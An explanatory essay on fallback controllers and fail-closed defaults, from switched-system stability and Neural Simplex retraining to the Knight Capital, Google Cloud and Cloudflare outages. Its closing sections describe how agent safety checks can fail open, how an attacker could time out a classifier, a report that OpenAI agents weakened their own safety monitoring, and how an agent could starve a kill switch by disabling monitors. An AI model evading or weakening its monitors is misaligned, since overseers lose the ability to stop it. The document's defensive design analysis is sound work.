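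*Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, a 1999 conference paper by Hespanha and Morse, introduced the idea of averaging. Averaging permits an occasional burst of quick switches, up to a number called the chatter bound. A burst of three could multiply the score by 64. If the score grows with the square of the deviation, the machine could stray eight times as far from its target before settling. The condition guarantees that the machine eventually settles, but not that it stays within its limits on the way.

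Designers should also not treat a fixed minimum time between switches found by another method as an average. *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (Della Rossa and Tanwani, 2024) gives an example with two stable modes. The system is stable if every gap between switches is at least 2.1 seconds. But if the gaps alternate between 1.1 and 4.7 seconds, which averages 2.9, the deviation grows by almost 10 percent each cycle.

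The larger difficulty for a learned channel is that usually nobody has proved a value of $\lambda$ with the channel on. The minimum wait should apply only to switching the channel back on, because it must never keep a faulty channel in control. Hespanha and Morse warn that a nonlinear system can diverge completely during a fixed wait. If the channel might trip again immediately after each return, there are two switches for every period on the baseline, so the wait has to be $2\ln\mu/\lambda$, or about 5.5 seconds in the example.

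### Automatic return or a latch

A latch stops the cycle of repeated trips by keeping the channel off until someone deliberately resets it. Whether it is worth the lost benefit depends mainly on what caused the trip:

| Cause of the trip | Suitable return | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A sensor signal that dropped out and came back | Automatic, after a wait | The monitor can check directly that the cause has gone |
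| Conditions outside the channel's training | Automatic, once conditions are well inside it again | The channel itself may be sound |
| An extreme or oscillating command | Latch | Switching off hides the symptom without repairing the channel |
| Learning that has gone wrong | Latch, then restore saved weights | The same weights would cause the same fault |
| Unknown | Latch, if the baseline can cope for long enough | A retry could repeat the harm |

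One compromise is to limit retries. If the software allows two automatic returns an hour and then latches off, a permanent fault can act at most three times. The redesigned MCAS is stricter and acts only once per high-angle event.

The latch has to survive a restart. Otherwise a computer that crashes and reboots will re-enable the channel that crashed it. The person who resets the latch also needs to know why the channel tripped, because a manual reset without that information is equivalent to an automatic reset with a delay.

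A latch, which keeps the channel off until someone resets it, does harm when the baseline is a poor substitute. Insulin pumps resume automation on their own when glucose readings return, which is sensible because the user may be asleep.

### Retraining while the baseline is in control

Early Simplex designs used a latch, and kept the advanced controller off until someone re-enabled it. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, worked out how a neural network could return automatically and avoid repeating its mistake. Much later work on return takes up the same two problems. Their method has five steps:

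1. The network proposes a command that would take the machine outside the baseline's recoverable region. The monitor rejects it and the baseline takes over.
2. The network keeps running in shadow mode, so it proposes a command at every step but none of them reaches the machine.
3. A simulator calculates where each proposed command would have led. Unrecoverable commands receive a large penalty, and the others receive a score for performance.
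4. A training program updates the network from these results. It does this only while the baseline is in control, so the network's weights stay frozen whenever the network is driving the machine.
5. The software simulates the machine under the retrained network for a set number of steps. It returns control only if the monitor would not trip during that time.

The network learns from its own rejected commands instead of copying the baseline. In a separate test, Phan and colleagues trained some networks by replacing each unrecoverable command with the baseline's command. All of these networks failed in all 1,000 test runs, while networks penalized for their own bad commands never failed.

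They tried the full method on three simulated systems: a pendulum balanced on a cart, an artificial pancreas that controls insulin between meals, and a rover driving around obstacles. They then tested each network without the monitor from 1,000 starting points, counting a failure when the network issued an unrecoverable command.

| | Pendulum | Artificial pancreas | Rover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with retraining available | 2,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
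| Runs in which the baseline took over | 28 | 250 | 456 |
| Failures in 1,000 tests before retraining | 976 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Failures in 1,000 tests after retraining | 0 | 0 | 8 |

The researchers had deliberately stopped training the pendulum and pancreas networks early, so both had plenty of room to improve. The pendulum network failed almost every time at first, yet the baseline took over in only 28 of 2,000 runs, so retraining must have fixed most of the problem very quickly. Average scores rose to 2.7 times their earlier level for the pendulum and 2.9 times for the pancreas.

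The return check looked ten steps ahead in both systems. In the pancreas test, the baseline stopped insulin, which is safe only for a while, so a latch would have been a bad choice. All 250 takeovers came in the first 400 runs. The paper attributes the improvement to 61 updates, which is hard to reconcile with 250 takeovers if the network updated at every step under the baseline.

The rover used a simpler return rule based on distance. At the rover's top speed, the baseline took over when an obstacle was 0.41 m away, and the network got control back only when the nearest obstacle was at least 0.81 m away.

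Retraining reduced the rover's failures before it reduced its timeouts. After 50,000 updates, failures had fallen from 100 to 43, but the number of runs that ran out of time had risen from 35 to 50. A return check based only on safety would have passed this version. After about 71,000 updates, only 22 runs ran out of time, and the rover reached its target in 970, up from 865 at the start. Ordinary training for 3 million more steps reduced failures only to 78. Shadow training concentrates on situations close to the boundary, which ordinary training seldom reaches.

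A mistaken return should lead only to another switch, because the monitor can still reject the next bad command, provided the recoverable region is correct. In these experiments, the return check used the same equations as the simulated machine, so its predictions were as accurate as possible. On a real machine, a network could pass the simulation and trip the monitor moments later.

### What later work added

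*Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2024) adapted the idea to physical robots, including one with four legs. When the learner nears the edge of its safe region, a verified controller, the teacher, takes over for a fixed number of steps to bring the robot back toward the middle before the learner resumes. Both controllers run all the time, because starting the teacher only when needed could cause a dangerous delay.

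While the teacher is in control, its actions replace the learner's in the stored training data. Phan and colleagues tried a similar method, and it failed in every run. The two projects used different learners and teachers, so their results may not conflict, but a designer should test both kinds of training data before choosing one.

Jäger and colleagues used nearly 1.2 million simulations of their delivery robot's fallback to decide how long to wait before turning the learned controller back on. The slowest recovery from any state in the permitted region took 12.45 seconds, so the robot kept the fallback in control for that long after every switch. On a square track, the learned controller alone averaged 0.73 m/s but strayed 1.38 m from the path, beyond the 1 m limit. With the fallback available, the robot stayed within 0.71 m but averaged only 0.49 m/s. Part of the slowdown came from the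 long wait, since the fallback was limited to 0.5 m/s.

Their 2026 design replaces the fixed wait with a check of the robot's state. It returns control when a score like $V$ falls to a set fraction of its value at the edge of a small stable region. If that fraction were 0.25, the robot's deviation would have to fall to half its value at the edge, because the score grows with the square of the deviation. The robot can also switch fallbacks during a recovery, but only to one with a shorter worst-case recovery time, so the switching must end.

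The stability proof covers the fallbacks but not the neural network. The state check shows that the robot has recovered, but not that the network has stopped making the mistake. Only Neural Simplex tests for that, by simulating the retrained network.

### Turning a channel on for the first time

Turning a channel on for the first time is like returning it to service, but with less evidence, and the same tools apply. In shadow mode, engineers can check for late outputs, wrong units and extreme corrections without risking the machine. If a channel runs in shadow mode for 1,000 hours without a bad command, they can be 95 percent confident that bad commands occur less than once every 330 hours or so under similar conditions.

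The machine never reacts to a channel in shadow mode, so a correction that would cause an oscillation looks harmless until the channel is connected.

Engineers next connect the channel with a small share of its authority, then raise the share in steps. With a quarter of its authority, a gain of 1.6 acts as 1.15, and a correction of 4 degrees acts as 1 degree. Engineers have to test every step, because a partial correction can be less stable than a full one or none.

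Restoring a channel's authority in stages can go wrong if the channel is still learning. Suppose the machine needs a correction of 4 degrees. At a quarter of full authority, only a quarter of the channel's output reaches the machine, so the channel learns to output 16 degrees. When an engineer then restores full authority, the machine receives all 16. Freezing the weights before each change in authority stops the output from growing further, but the engineer must also rescale anything the channel learned at the lower setting.

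Frozen weights also make it possible to roll back to an earlier version that worked, which keeps more of the benefit than returning to the plain baseline. Loading and checking that version takes time, so the baseline should take over first after a fault. Each saved version should include its authority limits and monitor thresholds, because settings tuned for one version may be wrong for another.

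### Changes after approval

Neural Simplex puts a changed network back in control after a short simulation. Regulators of medical devices and aircraft expect much more evidence than that.

In December 2022, the US Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority to approve planned changes to a medical device in advance. The FDA's guidance for devices that use AI, which it finalised in December 2024, asks for a predetermined change control plan with three parts:

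- a description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each update, with criteria it must meet
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. An update that fails its tests must not go into use. A plan can include automatic updates, and updates that differ between hospitals or patients, if it describes how the manufacturer will control them. An insulin pump could therefore retrain its controller under such a plan if the manufacturer defined the permitted changes and the tests beforehand.

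The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has taken a narrower approach. Its 2024 guidance on machine learning covers models that developers freeze before approval, not those that learn in operation. EASA began turning this guidance into formal rules with a proposal in November 2025. The FAA's roadmap makes the same distinction and would introduce AI in stages, starting where a failure would do less harm.

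The FDA can approve a procedure for changing a device, whereas the aviation agencies' material mainly supports approving each finished version. An airline channel that retrains between flights could fit the aviation approach if every new version went through the checks. Neither aviation agency's material offers a settled route to approval for a channel that changes its own weights in flight, as the F-15's networks did.

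## Fail-closed defaults in software and AI services

New aircraft software can take years to approve, but an online service may replace a learned component's settings every few minutes without anyone reviewing them first. Programmers therefore have to write the default into the code, and it has to cover every way the component can fail to give a usable answer.

### Writing the default into the code

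The switch is usually a feature flag, a setting that a program reads while it runs to decide whether to use a piece of code. Engineers can install new code everywhere with the flag off, turn it on for their own staff, then for one region, and turn it off within seconds if it causes problems. If the program can't find or read the flag, it should treat the flag as off.

Suppose a food delivery company estimates delivery times with a fixed formula, and a learned model supplies a gain that allows for traffic. The neutral value is 1. This pseudocode fetches the gain:

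```
NEUTRAL = 1.0

function get_gain(order):
    if read_flag("learned_gain", if_missing = OFF) is not ON:
        return NEUTRAL

    try:
        reply = model.predict(order, time_limit = 50 ms)
        if reply.age <= 60 s and 0.8 <= reply.gain <= 1.25:
            return reply.gain
        problem = "stale or out of range"
    on any error, including a missed time limit:
        problem = "no usable reply"

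    queue_alert(problem)
    return NEUTRAL
```

Only one line returns the model's gain, and the program reaches it only after every check has passed. This follows Saltzer and Schroeder's rule of refusing whatever lacks explicit permission. If the test instead rejected any gain below 0.8 or above 1.25, it would accept NaN ("not a number"), which computers produce for calculations such as zero divided by zero. Both comparisons are false for NaN, so the test would not reject it, and the customer's delivery time would become NaN too.

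The range check makes the estimate drop abruptly when the gain passes the upper limit. A gain of 1.25 turns a 40-minute estimate into 50 minutes, but a gain of 1.26 leaves it at 40. If the model often goes slightly over the limit on busy evenings, the program should clip those gains to 1.25 and use the neutral value of 1 only for gains far outside the range.

The time limit protects the rest of the website. If 1,000 orders arrive each second and the model answers in 20 milliseconds, about 20 orders are waiting for it at once. If the model hangs and the time limit is 30 seconds, 30,000 orders pile up, and the server may run out of memory and take down pages that never used the model. With a limit of 50 milliseconds, only 50 orders are waiting. A program that retries three times after each failure makes the problem worse by sending four times the normal load to a failing model. A circuit breaker,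 which arc42 lists among the variants of fail-safe defaults, stops calling the model after too many failures and returns the fallback immediately.

Permissions also go stale. A server that stores a job's permission to run will let the job continue after someone has withdrawn the permission, or after the system that issues permissions has crashed. An expiry time on each permission solves both problems, but the designer has to choose how long it lasts. If 10,000 jobs hold 30-second permissions and renew them halfway through, the system must handle about 670 renewals a second, and the jobs can keep running through any outage shorter than 15 seconds. One-second permissions would stop a job much sooner after its permission is withdrawn, but they need 20,000 renewals a second, and a one-second outage would stop every job.

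For settings files, the usual fallback is the last known good configuration, the most recent version that worked in service. The server loads each new file alongside the old one, tests it, and switches to it only if it passes.

### The flag that meant two things

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, took on unwanted shareholdings in 45 minutes that eventually cost it more than $460 million. This happened because a flag activated the wrong code, in software that did not use machine learning. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the SEC, the US stock market regulator, traces the failure back to 2003.

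Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. In 2003 the firm stopped using the router's Power Peg feature but left its code on the servers. Power Peg used a counter to stop when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg.

In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme and reused Power Peg's flag to activate it. Knight meant to remove the Power Peg code at the same time, but a technician missed one of the eight servers and nobody checked the work. On 1 August, orders with the flag set reached the eighth server, which ran Power Peg without its counter. The router made more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

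Knight Capital used a flag to turn on its new code and installed that code in stages, but it reused an old flag. Setting the flag ran the new code on seven servers and the old code on the eighth. A new flag would have taken almost no work, and the eighth server would probably have ignored it because the old code would not have recognised it.

The router also had no effective limiter or monitor. It did not compare outgoing orders with incoming ones, a check that would have exposed the fault almost at once. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but reaching it did not stop trading. The firm's positions grew by an average of roughly $2.5 million a second, to about $6.65 billion, so an automatic stop at that limit could have tripped within about a second. One of Knight's trading groups already had automatic shutdowns of this kind for some strategies.

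Starting at about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled" before the market opened at 9:30. The emails could have warned staff of the problem, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

The attempted fallback made the losses worse. While the router was still trading, Knight's engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly. The flag was still set on incoming orders, so those servers began running Power Peg as well. The previous version was not a known good one, because nobody had tested that part of it since 2005. Clearing the flag first should have left both versions idle. Disconnecting the router from the market would have been more reliable, but Knight had no procedure for when to do so. The firm settled the case without admitting or denying the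 findings.

### A quota check that closed the cloud

Google's Service Control checks requests to the company's cloud services against policies, including limits on how much each customer may use. On 29 May 2025 Google added a new quota check to it. According to the company's incident report, quoted in *When Red Buttons Arent Enough* (Congdon, 2025), Google installed the code region by region, but the part that later failed ran only after a particular kind of policy change. No such change occurred during the installation, so the rollout did not test that part.

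The new code had a "red-button" for turning it off, but it had no feature flag and did not handle missing values properly. A red button can't replace a flag because it leaves the code on until someone notices the damage, whereas a flag keeps the code off until someone decides to try it.

At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a policy change with blank fields entered the system. It spread worldwide within seconds, according to Google's report, as excerpted by Willison (2025). Service Control crashed when it read the blank fields, and its copies kept crashing in every region. Requests to Google Cloud, Google Workspace and Google's security products returned errors, according to a copy of the report on the status page of Ventrata, a customer. BTW Media's *one policy every region* notes that existing streaming and computing resources largely kept running, although customers had trouble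 using the controls to inspect, expand or repair them.

Google Cloud had a major outage when its quota check, a small part of the service, failed closed and caused requests to fail. If the check had failed open for two hours, some customers might have used more than their allowance. Google's engineers got most regions working within two hours by bypassing the check, according to TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage*. One region took much longer because its quota database became overloaded.

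Google then promised to redesign Service Control to fail open, so that a request could still go through when an individual check failed, Cyber Security News reports. It also promised flags for all critical changes to its programs. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* quotes the company as saying that a flag would have let it catch the fault in staging, before customers saw it. A flag would have done so only if the tests had included a policy that triggered the new code. Even without such a test, a flag would have confined the crash to the projects where Google had turned the feature on, however fast the bad policy spread.

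Failing open suits a quota check because the harm is small and builds up slowly, but it would be a poor default for a check on whether a stranger may read a customer's files. It can also become unsafe over time, as happened in another Google incident five weeks later. On 18 July a device that controlled part of the network became disconnected, and the network carried on without it. Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident*, which mirrors the company's account, records no effect on customers at 7:39 a.m. Eleven minutes later the layout of the network changed. Traffic began taking poor routes, some links became congested, and data went missing. The designer of a fail-open system has to estimate how long it can safely run that way, as with an insulin pump that holds its last dose.

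### A score of zero

Cloudflare carries web traffic for other companies' sites. One of its products is a learned adjustment channel in which a machine-learning model scores each request by how likely it is to come from a person, and customers can write rules that block requests with low scores. The proxy program that passes requests along can work without the scores.

The model depends on a file that lists its inputs, called features, and Cloudflare replaces the file every few minutes to keep up with new bots. On 18 November 2025 a change to database permissions filled the file with duplicates, as Cloudflare (2025) explains in its own report. The model normally used about 60 features, and the software had room for 200. The bad file had more than 200. (The report also describes the file as having doubled in size, although twice 60 would still have fitted.)

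The limit of 200 was a sensible protection for the server's memory, but the new version of the proxy had no instructions for what to do when a file exceeded it, so the proxy crashed. The older version kept running and gave every request a score of zero. Other Cloudflare products were affected in different ways, which makes the outage a useful comparison of defaults:

| Part of the service | What it did when something it needed failed | Effect |
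|---|---|---|
| New proxy | Returned an error for traffic that used the bot module | Visitors could not reach the sites |
| Old proxy | Scored all traffic as zero | Sites that blocked bots also blocked people |
| Access, which controls logins to companies' applications | Refused new logins but kept existing sessions | Nobody got in unchecked, but many users could not log in |
| Email security | Carried on without one source of sender reputations | Mail arrived, with less accurate spam detection |

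The email product had the best outcome, because losing one source of evidence only made it somewhat less accurate. Access also worked as it should, since letting people into private applications unchecked could have been worse than shutting them out for an hour and a half. The new proxy's failure had no similar justification, because nobody would choose to take a website offline when its bot detector breaks.

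The zero was in some ways more dangerous than the crash because it looked like a real score, and customers' rules treated it as one. An error message would at least have shown that something had failed. Customers who did not use the scores in their rules did not notice a problem.

Changing the default to a different number would still have caused failures for some customers. Suppose one site blocks scores below 30 and another lets scores above 80 skip a security check. A default of 0 blocks everyone at the first site, while a default of 99 lets every bot skip the check at the second. A default of 50 works for both but blocks everyone at a third site that blocks scores below 60. The channel needs a separate result meaning "no score", and each customer needs to choose in advance how to handle it. A newspaper might let everyone in, and a ticket shop under attack by bots might ask for an extra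 check.

Keeping the last known good file would have been enough for the new proxy. The first errors reached customers at 11:28 UTC, and most traffic recovered at 14:30, after engineers had manually restored an earlier file. If each server had refused the oversized file and kept its old one, the model would have been about three hours out of date at worst and might have missed some new bots.

Servers returned to service automatically, which made the fault harder to diagnose. At first only part of the database had the new permissions, so each five-minute refresh could produce a good file or a bad one. The network repeatedly recovered and failed, and engineers suspected an attack. A latch that held every server on its old file after the first bad one would have stopped this cycle and given the engineers a clearer signal.

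The controls for dealing with the fault also failed. Cloudflare's login page relied on Turnstile, the company's product for telling people from bots. Turnstile was down, so most customers who wanted to change their rules could not log in. Cloudflare's debugging tools also slowed the network by using a lot of processing power to add detail to each error. The pseudocode queues its alert for this reason, and a busy service should count repeated errors and send one alert for all of them.

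Cloudflare said it would check its own configuration files as strictly as files from users, add more kill switches and review how each proxy module fails. A kill switch would have kept the new proxy running, but it would not have determined what customers' rules on the old proxy should do without a score.

### When the check on an agent does not answer

AI agents are models that carry out tasks by running commands and operating other programs. Developers often place a permission check or a safety classifier (a second model that looks for harmful content) between the agent's proposal and the action. Those checks run on servers that can crash or respond late.

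Some products have let the work continue in that case. According to Microsoft's 2025 documentation for its Azure OpenAI service, a request completed without filtering if the content filter was down or too slow. The response then carried an error in place of the filter's results, so a customer's program could detect the problem and discard the answer. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, let users add their own checks, called hooks, that ran before an action. According to its 2025 documentation, a hook blocked the action by ending with exit code 2. Most other error codes, including the 1 that a crashed program commonly returns, left the action to the product's ordinary permission rules, so a hook that crashed this way failed open, perhaps without the user knowing.

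The cost rule gives some support to that choice. Suppose 1 proposed action in 10,000 is harmful. When the classifier is down, letting an action through is better on average unless the harm is more than about 10,000 times the benefit. Few mistakes in a draft email are that bad, but deleting a company's only copy of its accounts might be.

This calculation assumes that the classifier fails at random. An attacker who finds an input that makes it time out can send that input along with a harmful request, and then nearly every unchecked action is harmful. A designer should therefore let a check fail open only when the damage would be tolerable even if every unchecked action were harmful, which is usually true of reading a public web page but not of sending money.

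Refusing can also do damage when it interrupts a task. If an agent is moving customer records to a new database and loses permission after deleting the old copies but before writing the new ones, stopping loses the records. arc42 warns about partial transitions that leave a system neither working nor safe. Arranging the task so that it can stop safely after any step avoids this problem. The agent copies the records, checks the copies and only then deletes the originals, so an interruption leaves two copies at worst.

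Refusing does the most harm when the agent is repairing the system that the permission check runs on. A rule with no exceptions would block the repair, much as Cloudflare's broken login page kept customers from their own settings. Engineers usually keep an emergency account for this situation, with a separate login and a record of every use. It should belong to a person, because an agent with access to it could bypass every other check.

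Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, describe a system for engineering and space operations in which learned models propose actions and a separate rules engine checks each consequential action against hard limits before it runs. The engine vetoes any proposal that breaks a limit, whatever its other strengths. Grosvenor and colleagues compare this design to the Simplex architecture and object to the common practice of having a second language model judge the first, because the two may share blind spots. In one experiment, a measure of how well aerodynamic simulations captured the air next to an aircraft's surface fell 13 percentage points when the rules layer was removed. This result bears more on simulation quality than on safety, and it comes from the company that built the system. Such a veto is fail-closed only if the software also blocks actions when the rules engine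 doesn't respond.

ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed that October that agents had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks. This is a strong reason to keep the off switch out of an agent's reach. In practice, the agent's account cannot edit the flags, the permission list or the monitor's code, and the check runs on a machine the agent does not control.

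### Thirty-five seconds

OpenAI has built a switch of this kind for its own research. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, a central system can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes that system, which covers training, evaluation and data processing.

According to *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, monitoring models inspect the reasoning and actions of the model in training. If they find a serious problem, they send the job's identifier to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the server that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it doesn't. The refusal can be delayed by up to 35 seconds because stored permissions have not yet expired. OpenAI is trying to shorten this delay.

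If Control Room breaks down, or someone shuts it off or tampers with it, the servers refuse all requests from the jobs it covers until it is working again. An agent that attacked Control Room would therefore stop itself. The agent would gain more by weakening the monitors, since Control Room would then receive no order to halt, so Control Room needs a heartbeat from each monitor.

Whether 35 seconds is fast enough depends on what the job can do in that time. An agent that issues a command every two seconds could issue 17 more. At the average rate of Knight's losses, 35 seconds would have cost about $6 million instead of $460 million. But the 35 seconds start only when a monitor or a person triggers the stop, so the time taken to notice the problem is extra. Cutting off the model's output also doesn't undo what the agent has already done. A program it has started on another computer can keep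 running until something else stops it.

This strict default suits research because a Control Room failure would leave expensive computers idle and delay experiments, but no customer would lose a service. The system already covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, and the company is extending it to the rest of its research. OpenAI's public services have separate arrangements for shutting a model down. The tradeoff is different there because people and businesses depend on the answers, and a single failed switch that refused every request would cause an outage like Google's.
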